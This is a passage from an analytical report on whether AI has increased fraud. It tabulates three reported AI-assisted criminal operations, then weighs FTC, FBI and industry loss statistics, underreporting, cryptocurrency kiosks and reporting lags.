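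| Operation | Targets | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organizations | Much of the intrusion, analysis and writing | Directed the operation |
| Espionage, 2025 | About 30 organizations | 80% to 90% of the work | Chose targets, approved major steps |
| Fake dating agency, 2026 | Hundreds of people at a time | First contact and some later replies | Handled payments |

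None of these operations comes near the millions of tailored attacks that the cheap-labor argument allows for. The most automated ones had the fewest targets, and people still handled the step where money changed hands in the operation that had the most. But all three used models hosted by AI companies, and operations that run downloadable models on their own computers wouldn't appear in such reports.

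### Why the totals cannot settle the question

A modest increase in people's willingness to complain could explain the recorded increases. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private group that handles consumer complaints. If that share rose to 5.6% and the number of victims stayed the same, complaints would increase by 17%, as they did at the FBI in 2025.

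Estimates that correct for underreporting vary widely. The FTC estimates that older Americans lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025. The Consumer Federation of America multiplies the FBI's total of reported losses by 7.1 to reach $148.2 billion for people of all ages. Multiplying every year's losses by the same number can't show whether victims have become more likely to report.

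Worldwide estimates of scam losses don't separate individualized attacks from the rest. Some reports put the losses at $422 billion a year and others at $442 billion, a figure that the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group, published from a 2025 survey. The difference of less than 5% is small compared with the ninefold range in the FTC's estimate.

Payment methods also changed while AI was improving. American losses through cryptocurrency kiosks, machines that turn cash into cryptocurrency, rose by 58% in 2025 to $389 million. A convenient new way to pay can increase the number of victims even if labor costs stay the same. Cryptocurrency as a whole is a less likely explanation for that year's rise in total losses, because losses involving it grew by 22%, slightly more slowly than the total. It was involved in 54% of all losses reported to the FBI but at least 74% of the AI-related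 ones. Frauds in which victims mention AI therefore tend to depend less on banks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of lower labor costs from the effect of easier ways to collect the money.

Finally, the records lag behind the technology. Investment frauds can take 18 months to come to light, so many of the complaints filed in 2025 concern conversations that began in 2024 or earlier. By the estimates for romance fraud, an LLM cost several times as much as a captive worker in early 2025 and became cheaper only later. If those estimates are right, the latest full-year American figures mostly cover a period when the largest syndicates had little financial reason to have LLMs conduct the conversations.
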